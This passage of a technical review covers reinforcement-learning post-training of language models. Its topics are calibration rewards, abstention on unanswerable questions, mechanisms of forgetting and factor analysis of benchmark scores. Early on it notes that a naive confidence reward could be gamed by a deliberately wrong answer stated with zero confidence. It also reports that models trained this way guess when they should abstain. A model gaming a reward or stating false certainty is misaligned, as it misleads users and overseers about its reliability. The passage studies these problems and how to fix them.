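The last term is zero when c equals p and negative otherwise, so the model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. When p is 0.7, stating a confidence of 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, and stating a confidence of 1 gives 0.40. The highest possible average reward for an answer is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

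If the reward were only −(c − z)², where c is the model's stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The full reward prevents this by adding z. A real attempt with a 20% chance of being correct, stated with 20% confidence, then earns 0.04 on average, compared with zero for a deliberate mistake.

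The logarithmic score is also best when the stated confidence is accurate, but it does not work as the penalty because it has no lower limit. If it replaced the squared term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the zero for a deliberate mistake. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded score of this type can work with a suitable weight. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes further conditions for rewards that improve both accuracy and calibration, and a range of rewards that deliberately favour overconfidence or underconfidence.

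The table compares the two rewards on the same base model. For the model trained on HotpotQA, the other tests are the six described above, and for the model trained on mathematics, they are five tests outside mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy on target | ECE on target | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with HotpotQA models) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
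| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (compared with mathematics models) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with confidence reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The confidence reward lowered accuracy on the target task by less than a point and greatly reduced ECE. AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model learned to separate right answers from wrong ones better, not just to lower its confidence on every answer. Without the written analysis of uncertainty, the model trained with this reward still had an ECE of only 0.09 on HotpotQA, so the analysis is not the main cause of the better calibration. Calibration also improved on the other tests, but ECE there was still high, at 0.21 to 0.25, and the model sometimes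 gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

### Limits of the confidence reward, and alternatives

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy on hard problems. Qwen3-8B scored 32.8% on AIME 2024 when trained with the confidence reward, compared with 40.0% when trained with ordinary RL and also required to state its confidence. The gap is about two problems, and the average difference over the five tests was only 0.9 points. The form of the reward may still matter. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected ordinary reward but only 0.03 to the expected confidence reward, which therefore gives less incentive to improve on problems the model rarely solves.

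Their own method rewards the answer and the confidence separately, and each reward affects only its own part of the text. The confidence target is a mixture of whether this answer was right and how often the model solved the problem across several attempts. Average accuracy was 60.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.128, so better calibration doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues identified another limit, which is that on-policy training can only reward confidence values the model actually states. Before RL, the three reasoning models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. If a model states 30% once in 1,000 answers, a batch of 16 has less than a 2% chance of including that value. After training with the confidence reward, Qwen3-8B still relied on a few high values. Its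 success rate was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

ECE fell during this training but AUROC did not rise, so the model seems to have learned how confident to be on average without getting better at spotting its own mistakes. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, however, training the same model with the same reward raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75.

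Wang and colleagues add a round of supervised fine-tuning before RL to broaden the range of confidence figures the model gives. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The model learns the confidence targets for all the answers but imitates the reasoning in only the right ones. Across 16 benchmarks and five RL methods, this improved both ECE and AUROC and left accuracy about the same.

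Fan and colleagues calculate confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model write a number. They reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and compare their probabilities at a fixed point after the answer. If the high-confidence token has a probability of 3% and the low-confidence token 1%, the confidence is 3/(3 + 1) = 75%. This figure can take any value between 0 and 100%, and training can adjust it directly without relying on the model to sample a useful number. Fan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods on mathematics and code.

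In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask the model to predict whether its answer will succeed, rather than scoring its confidence, and give extra weight in training to answers whose outcome it predicted wrongly. On science questions, the share of predicted successes that failed was 21% to 25% at the end of training, compared with 34% for the original method. The evidence that the predictions caused the improvement is weaker, because a control that weighted only failures reached 25% on the same questions, and on a tool-use task a control with random weights did about as well as the full method.

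### Questions that have no answer

A model can also express uncertainty by abstaining, which means saying that it doesn't know, asking for missing information or explaining why a question has no definite answer. When training rewards correct answers and gives zero for anything else, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used RL to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They tested the models before and after training on three sets of unanswerable questions, two in mathematics and one about facts. Every prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. All four models abstained less often after RL. On 600 mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's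 abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%.

The rate was only 30% before RL, so the model was already poor at recognising such problems. The scoring also accepted only the exact phrase "I don't know" as the final answer, so a response that explained what was missing and gave no number would have failed. Some of the measured decline may therefore mean only that the model used that phrase less often.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, and rewarded the models for abstaining on those. The table compares this training with ordinary RL. SelfAware is the set of factual questions, such as where all aliens live. The GSM8K problems are all answerable.

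| Model | Abstains, mathematics: ordinary RL | Abstains, mathematics: 10% unanswerable | Abstains, SelfAware: ordinary RL | Abstains, SelfAware: 10% unanswerable | GSM8K: ordinary RL | GSM8K: 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |
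| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |

Three of the four models learned to abstain far more often than before RL, but their GSM8K scores fell by two to five points. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems to learn this. Accuracy on answerable math problems stayed high, so the models were not abstaining on every math problem. The same check isn't possible for factual questions, because the SelfAware questions in the test were all unanswerable. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% doesn't show that it can tell which factual questions have answers.

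*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, missing details, outdated information or no agreed answer. A language model judges whether each response abstains, so an abstention counts however it is worded. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time on answers from two ordinary models, but this check did not include reasoning models.

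Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from, even on mathematics and science. Both had learned by imitating long solutions, so this is evidence about supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. Evidence about RL comes from Kirichenko and colleagues' tests of successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The earlier stages mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context, but the final stage, RL with checkable rewards, reduced it.

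The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting one of them reason longer raised its accuracy but left abstention the same or made it worse. A system prompt describing when to abstain recovered some of the loss. The models therefore seem to detect at least some of the problems but fail to act on them.

### Abstention in 2026

Reasoning models still had trouble abstaining in September 2026. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions from six model families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Although the prompt warned them that information might be missing, the reasoning models were less accurate at abstaining than at answering, whereas the instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining. The reasoning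 models also abstained less reliably than people did, although the human results come from 83 participants and only 24 questions.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training widened the gap between answering and abstaining. But this gap also widens when a model gets better at answering and its abstention rate stays the same, so it has the same flaw as calibration error. Abstention rates are a better guide to whether anything was lost.

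The researchers found that the models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going. The researchers therefore trained four models with a reward that penalises reasoning beyond that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models answered ordinary questions about as well as before. The training questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so the models might improve less on unfamiliar kinds of question.

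A more general approach is to give partial credit for abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value k between 0 and 1 for abstaining. Answering then earns more than abstaining, on average, only if the model's chance of being right is greater than k.

This can fail badly. If k is 0.4 and the model solves 20% of the problems, abstaining earns twice as much on average as trying, so training pushes the model to abstain on nearly everything. It then makes so few attempts that it has no successes to learn from. In a maze task, standard RL with k at 0.4 soon produced a policy that always chose the safe option, while k at 0.1 produced one that almost never did.

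Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity:

(1 − k) × log(chance of success) + k × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm of the success rate falls steeply as success becomes rare, so the pressure to try again grows instead of disappearing. Researchers trained small Qwen3 base models on mathematics this way, with a sentence in each prompt that set how cautious to be. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 points. If the least cautious setting never abstained, it solved about 21% of the problems, and the most cautious setting answered about 27% and got about two-thirds of those right.

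### What a loss of calibration says about generality

As with instruction following, a loss of calibration or abstention is only weak evidence that the gain in accuracy was narrow, because the reward doesn't score these behaviours. Damani and colleagues trained the same base model on two different tasks, which allows a direct check. Training on HotpotQA raised accuracy there by 23 points but hardly changed it on other tests. Training on mathematics raised accuracy there by 17 points and by almost five on tests outside mathematics. Yet ECE on the other tests got worse by similar amounts, 0.06 and 0.04, so the calibration losses alone don't show which gain had spread.

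On HotpotQA, the confidence reward removed nearly all the calibration error and kept almost all of the accuracy gain. It did not make the gain much more general, since the resulting model was only about three points more accurate than the base model on the other tests.

AUROC may be more informative about ability than ECE. A developer can reduce an overconfident model's ECE by lowering all its confidence scores, without knowing which answers are wrong. A high AUROC requires the model to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right, and a model that has become better at reasoning in general should also be better at checking its own work. To test this, researchers could give a model the same brief confidence training before and after RL on mathematics, then compare its AUROC on other subjects, using questions it answers about equally well both times.

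## Why training in one area causes losses in another

Training a model on one subject can affect its other abilities because they all share one set of weights, but this doesn't explain why some training runs cause large losses and others hardly any. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the difference: how far training moves the model's outputs, which problem-solving strategies it favours, and whether updates for different subjects work against each other.

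The cause of a loss affects what one can infer from it. If a model got worse because it copied a teacher's writing style, the loss is weak evidence about how general its new mathematical skill is. But if it got worse because it came to prefer methods that suit only mathematics, the same change produced both the gain and the loss.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT and RL by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They tracked its earlier abilities with six benchmarks, including IFEval and the programming test HumanEval. As the RL models got better at the new task, their scores on these benchmarks stayed almost level. The SFT models' scores fell further as they improved on the new task, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters,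 so using a larger model didn't prevent it.

Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they used a small image network. They first trained it a little on handwritten digits and items of clothing, then only on the digits, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In the digit task, any digit of the right parity was correct, so the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 for a picture of a 4. For each possible predictor, they fitted a curve to the runs and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

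| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, starting model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between output distributions) | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in the weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

The SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve, so the network forgot about as much at a given divergence with either method. In the language models, the fit between divergence and forgetting had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

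A correlation like this could arise because more aggressive training increases both drift and forgetting. The "oracle" experiment is better evidence because it changed the drift deliberately. Suppose that, when shown an even digit, the network initially gives each of the five even digits a probability of 20%. One teacher always answers 0, another answers 0 or 4 equally often, and a third uses all five digits equally. All three are always right, but if the network learns to match one of them, its divergence from the starting point (with the trained network first) is ln 5 = 1.61 for the first, ln 2.5 = 0.92 for the second and zero for the third.

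Shenfeld and colleagues used the first two teachers for ordinary SFT. For the oracle, they calculated the perfectly accurate labels closest to the network's own predictions. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL's advantage does not come from the algorithm itself. They could do this only in the small network, because nobody can calculate the closest solution over all possible texts.

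Drift also appears in the models' internal representations. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much training changed each model's representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score on which 1 means no change. The RL model scored 0.94, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. Huan and colleagues also found that SFT on mathematics shifted internal representations and token probabilities more than RL did.

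### Why on-policy training moves a model less

On-policy training can only reward answers the model writes, so it mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the teacher may write an answer the model would almost never have written.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%.

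| Outcome | Start | Keep only the right answers | Copy a teacher who uses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, method A | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| Right, method B | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| Wrong | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Divergence from the start, trained model first | 0 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

Both trained models are always right, but the one that copies the teacher has moved much further from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes a model always right. They also prove that RL converges to this solution under idealised conditions, which real neural networks generally don't meet.

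Cheng and colleagues follow the small updates of actual training and reach a slightly different result. They find that after RL without a KL penalty, the model uses only whichever correct method it preferred at the start. In the example, method A would rise to 100%, with a divergence of 1.20. The model would lose some variety but still move less than if it had copied the teacher.

According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai and colleagues (2025) instead attribute RL's advantage to its learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two explanations on the chemistry questions. A model trained with an on-policy method that ignored wrong answers kept its earlier abilities about as well as one trained with ordinary RL. A model trained on other models' right and wrong answers forgot roughly as much as one trained with SFT. On this task at least, where the answers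 came from mattered more than whether the method learned from wrong ones.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same contrast in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. RL improved the target task without noticeable losses elsewhere, while SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model caused clear forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most cases.

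One of their results does not fit the theory well. In a third method, Self-SFT, the starting model answered all the questions before training and then learned from its correct answers. These answers come from the distribution in the table's third column, the closest one that is always right. Self-SFT should therefore preserve earlier abilities about as well as RL, but the model lost much more of them for a similar gain.

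The training settings may explain this. A fixed set contains only a few of the answers the model could give, and repeated training on it can make the model copy those particular answers. Self-SFT also needed a high learning rate, because at a tenth of that rate the model forgot less but never reached the same score on the target task. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting, as did SFT on answers produced during an RL run. So a developer may get most of the benefit without generating new answers at every step.

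### Old and new behaviour as two peaks

Chen and colleagues explain the difference between SFT and RL by the direction of the KL divergence each minimises. SFT puts the ideal model first, which heavily penalises a model for giving a teacher's answer a low probability. RL with a KL penalty puts the trained model first, so the penalty depends only on what the trained model writes. One might expect RL to forget more, because the model can end up producing one good kind of answer and no longer produce the others.

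Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which old and new behaviour are two separate bell curves. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old behaviour to reach the new one. RL reduced the model's overlap with the old behaviour by 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and SFT reduced it by 0.64. When the model had two curves, with one already covering the old behaviour, RL moved the spare curve and left the other almost unchanged. SFT shifted probability away from the curve covering the old behaviour, and the overlap fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models are more like the second case.

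Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn this picture into theorems. Let β be the share of probability that the model gives to old behaviour. If old and new behaviour don't overlap and the training data contain only the new kind, the SFT loss includes the term

−ln(1 − β)

This is 0.69 when β is 50%, 0.11 when it is 10%, and zero when it is zero. SFT can therefore always reduce its loss by shrinking the old share, even if the model already represents both kinds of behaviour perfectly. Mixing old examples into the data prevents this. If 20% of the examples are old, the best value of β is 20%.

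In their analysis, RL keeps the old behaviour partly by assumption, because the target for RL includes a fixed share of old behaviour while the data for SFT include none. That assumption is reasonable for RL with a KL penalty, which rewards staying near the starting model, but it doesn't explain why RL forgets so little without one. The analysis also assumes that old and new behaviour compete for the same probability. In a real model they usually follow different prompts, and giving better answers to equations doesn't require giving fewer poems to people who ask for them, so the competition has to come from the shared weights.

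A teacher's style can cause errors through those weights even when every demonstration is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple classifier in which several tokens express the same answer, as "4" and "four" do. Suppose the model gives the right meaning a probability of 60%, split evenly between two wordings, and the wrong meaning 40%, also split evenly. The two most likely tokens, at 30% each, are both right. If the model learns a habit that splits the wrong meaning 35% to 5%, the most likely token becomes a wrong one, although the right meaning still has 60%.

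Liang and colleagues prove that if the teacher prefers certain wordings more strongly for one meaning than for the other, SFT can cause such errors on a task the model had already mastered. RL causes no errors in the same model, because the reward does not depend on wording. The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference between wordings and is trained with exact average updates, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how much real forgetting it causes.

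### Drift on old tasks

Luo and colleagues dispute the idea that RL is naturally resistant to forgetting. The table shows the average accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks learned one after another. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO, and CPO is their method for reducing forgetting.

| Training | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Change in points |
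|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | −22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | −10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | −6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | −14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | −2.4 |

RL clearly caused forgetting, though less than SFT did. The two papers agree on which method causes more forgetting, but not on whether the losses under RL are small enough to ignore. Learning five different tasks in succession is also a harder test than learning one.

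Luo and colleagues argue that researchers should measure drift on the old tasks. A model could change a great deal on chemistry questions without changing on poems, or the reverse. Drift on the new task is a good substitute only when old and new prompts are similar. They derive a limit on the loss:

|old-task score before − old-task score after| ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

Here B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on old-task prompts, with the model before the new training as the first argument.

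With scores from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the loss to 22 points. A divergence that small is about the same as moving an even choice between two tokens from 50% to 50.7%. At 0.002 per token, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than one point would require a divergence of about 0.0000002 per token. The formula shows that a large loss is impossible without some drift on the old task, but it is far too loose to predict the size of a real loss. It also sets no minimum loss, because a model can drift without getting worse.

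The usual KL penalty in RL applies to prompts from the current task. Luo and colleagues conclude that it doesn't reliably prevent forgetting across their three model sizes, although in the table it reduced the loss by about four points. They also suggest that RL's Razor partly credits this penalty for RL's advantage, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained the models in that paper without it.

CPO instead discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Final accuracy was 67.3% with CPO, but only 56.2% when Luo and colleagues protected the same number of randomly chosen weights. It therefore matters which weights move, which may be why the total change in the weights predicted forgetting so poorly in the small image network.

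A more direct challenge to RL's Razor comes from Padmanabhan and colleagues, who fine-tuned two models on invented news articles or biomedical documents. They correlated the divergence on the training documents with the losses on IFEval and a mathematics test. The eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, with five positive and three negative.

Each correlation is based on only six points. It would have to be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to be statistically significant, so none of these correlations shows that the relationship is absent or reversed. The study included no RL runs, and some of the biomedical runs caused little forgetting, which left little to predict.

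Fine-tuning on the news articles lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 80.7% to 65.8%, and adding a KL penalty for drift on the training documents raised the result only to 69.8%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 85.3% to 68.1% without the penalty and to 64.9% with it. The penalty therefore didn't reliably protect other abilities.

Divergence on the new task seems to be a useful warning sign for comparing many runs on one task, but not a dependable measure of harm. Measuring divergence on a sample of off-target prompts is a more direct check for harm, and it needs no scoring rule, which helps with abilities that are hard to grade. A small value shows that training changed little on those prompts, but not whether the gain is general.

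### Strategies that training favours

Cheng and colleagues propose an explanation for why the same amount of drift can help one task and harm another. In their model, a language model first picks a strategy and then uses it to work out an answer. RL makes a strategy more likely if it works on the training problems, and this preference spreads to other problems that the language model represents similarly.

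For a single training problem, the rule is

new probability of a strategy ∝ old probability × (its probability on the training problem after training / before training)^c

The exponent c measures how similarly the model represents the two problems. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the two strategies are algebra and checking every case. On a training problem that only algebra solves, RL raises the probability of algebra from 50% to 90%. On a scheduling puzzle, the model initially uses algebra 70% of the time and checks cases 30% of the time. With c = 0.5, the weight for algebra becomes 0.7 × √(0.9/0.5) = 0.94, and that for checking cases becomes 0.3 × √(0.1/0.5) = 0.13. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the model checks cases 12.5% of the time, down from 30%.

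Suppose the model always carries out a suitable strategy correctly. Its success rate then falls from 30% to 12.5% if the puzzle requires checking cases, and rises from 70% to 87.5% if it requires algebra. The KL divergence is the same in both cases. If c were zero, training on algebra would not affect the puzzle, and if c were −0.5, it would make the model more likely to check cases.

If training continues to its limit with a very weak KL penalty, the model keeps only the strategies with the most support from the training problems. When all the training problems are equally similar to the puzzle, a strategy that solves all ten eventually replaces one that solves nine. Strategies with equal support keep their original proportions relative to each other, so if two strategies each solve every training problem, the model still uses both.

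Unlike RL, SFT strengthens only the strategies that the teacher demonstrates. Suppose algebra and checking cases both solve every training problem, but the teacher always uses algebra. In the limit, RL leaves the model's 70% to 30% preference on the puzzle unchanged, while SFT stops the model from checking cases at all. SFT can therefore cause wider losses, but it can also do better than RL when the teacher's strategies suit the other task.

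Cheng and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way by comparing Qwen3-14B-Base before and after RL on mathematics. Each version wrote 16 answers to each of 240 questions from six benchmarks, and another language model identified the strategies. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). On one programming question, the starting model used three strategies, while all 16 answers after RL used the same one.

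After RL, about 12.7% of the model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

These results fit the theory but don't test its main prediction, that losses occur where a task needs a strategy that training suppressed. A direct test would train one model on problems that only one strategy can solve, train another on problems that only a different strategy can solve, and check whether each model failed on puzzles that need the other's strategy. The mathematics also assumes that the model's representations of problems stay fixed and that training problems don't affect one another, neither of which is true of a real network. If the theory is right, a prompt that names the suppressed strategy should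 recover some of the loss, and training on problems that require several strategies should prevent it.

### Conflict between subjects

Developers usually want one model to be good at several subjects. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on code, then mathematics, then question answering, then creative writing.

| Test | After code | After mathematics | After question answering | After creative writing |
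|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 52.7 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| Mathematics | 59.6 | 66.5 | 59.9 | 57.7 |
| Question answering | 60.9 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Creative writing | 82.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 86.5 |

The mathematics score fell by nearly nine points after the mathematics training stage and ended lower than it was before that stage. Scores for the other abilities changed much less.

An obvious possible cause is a conflict between gradients. The gradient for a subject gives the direction to move the weights to improve at that subject. Researchers compare two gradients by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular. Ding and colleagues measured these cosines while training a separate model on all four subjects together. Across the whole model, the cosine for mathematics and question answering stayed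 close to zero.

The overall cosine between two gradients can be near zero even if they conflict in part of the network, because equal agreement elsewhere cancels the conflict out. Ding and colleagues found that the gradients consistently agreed in some parts of the network and consistently conflicted in others. They found a similar split in the finished single-subject models. Among the neurons that had changed most in both models, the changes tended to oppose each other in layers 3 to 6 and to agree in layers 14 to 21. A near-zero cosine is also weak evidence because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

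Gradients can also fail to show the damage because, once a model has finished training on mathematics, its mathematics gradient is close to zero: no small step in any direction improves it much. The harm from a later change then depends mainly on curvature, which is how steeply the error rises as the weights move away from that point. A small move of size s in a direction with curvature k adds about ½ks² to the error, so for moves of the same size, the damage is roughly proportional to the curvature. Ding and colleagues found that curvature was four to seven times higher in the direction they identified as harmful than in comparable random directions.

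They chose that direction by looking for neurons that both subjects use heavily and that the later training changed. Mathematics and question answering share about two-thirds of their most active 10% of neurons. Ding and colleagues describe the sets of most-changed neurons as only weakly overlapping, but their figures are consistent with two subjects sharing up to about a third of these neurons, compared with 10% by chance. They also found that most weights hardly changed, though this may depend on numerical precision. Shenfeld and colleagues saw similarly sparse changes in their RL models, but the sparsity disappeared when they stored the weights more precisely.

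The best evidence that the damage is local is that undoing a selected 9.8% of the changes from the question-answering stage restored 57.4% of the mathematics score lost in that stage, or nearly four points. This had little effect on question answering. It also required no further training, so the model could not have relearned the mathematics. After all four stages, brief extra training on mathematics raised the score from 57.7 to 66.0, but this is less conclusive because the training could have taught the skill again.

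When developers train on several subjects at once, interference can also build up from one step to the next. Lin, Wang and colleagues (*One Step, One Lead*, 2026) looked for tokens that one update makes less likely and the next makes more likely, so that the second update partly undoes the first. The amount of reversal correlated with later damage to a task at 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69). Agreement between gradients at a single step correlated with that damage at about −0.2, and some updates caused substantial damage even though the gradients agreed.

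The interval is wide, so the relationship could be quite weak. Lin and colleagues also used the previous update to predict which tokens the next one would reverse. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.567, barely better than guessing.

*CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) tries to prevent conflicts during training rather than repair them afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B were trained on instruction following, then general chat, then mathematics. After each stage, the method records the main directions in which the weights moved. In later stages, it multiplies the part of each update that continues in those directions by 1.2 and the part that goes against them by 0.2. It leaves the rest unchanged, so the model can still learn things unrelated to the earlier stages.

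This assumes that moving back along an earlier direction undoes the ability learned there, an idea similar to the one behind CPO. The method had the highest average score on both models, but beat the next best by only 1.0 and 0.9 points. Zhang and colleagues report results from only one random seed, so a lead that small could be due to chance in training. The full method also uses a new way of scoring chat answers, so the lead may not come entirely from protecting earlier abilities.

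## What correlations across many models show

The experiments described so far follow a single model through training. When researchers compare many finished models instead, those that are better at mathematics are usually better at everything else too, which might suggest that improving one ability improves the others.

### Correlations and the general factor

Suppose researchers test a large number of models on three benchmarks and find that every pair has a correlation of 0.7.

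| | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Coding | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Principal component analysis condenses a table of models' benchmark scores. After rescaling the benchmarks to have equal spread, it finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The second component captures the most remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first.

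If K benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r, the first component weights them equally and explains this share of the variance:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

In the example, the first component explains (1 + 2 × 0.7)/3 = 80% of the variance. If the three benchmarks were unrelated, each component would explain 33%. With ten unrelated benchmarks, each would explain 10%, so a given percentage is more impressive with more benchmarks.

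Factor analysis is a related method that separates the variation benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one. A general factor is one on which every benchmark depends positively. The idea comes from Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people's test scores.

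### How much one factor explains

The share is often higher in language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Each benchmark correlated above 0.76 with the factor, so the factor accounts for at least 58% (0.76²) of the variance in each.

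Models' benchmark scores correlate nearly as strongly between subjects as within them. The research group Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. However, some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and with so few, a correlation of 0.73, the overall median, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.98.

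Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three in 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor in 591 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to analyses that don't meet the method's requirements, such as a broad enough set of tests. The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which are too small to keep.

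### Epoch AI's single score and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI goes further and gives each model a single capability score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. If a is 2 and C is half a unit above D, the predicted score is 73%. Estimating C and D makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. This is necessary because the data contain only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

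The method assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability, so the score itself doesn't show that a single ability exists. How well the score predicts results is better evidence. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explain 81% of the variance on average. The errors also show a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several of them doing worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

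Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, finds the same pattern using principal components. The first component explains about half the variance. This is less than in the other studies, but the benchmarks are also more varied and include video and computer use. The second component gives positive weight to agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, and negative weight to vision tests and very hard mathematics. It is nicknamed "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Claude.

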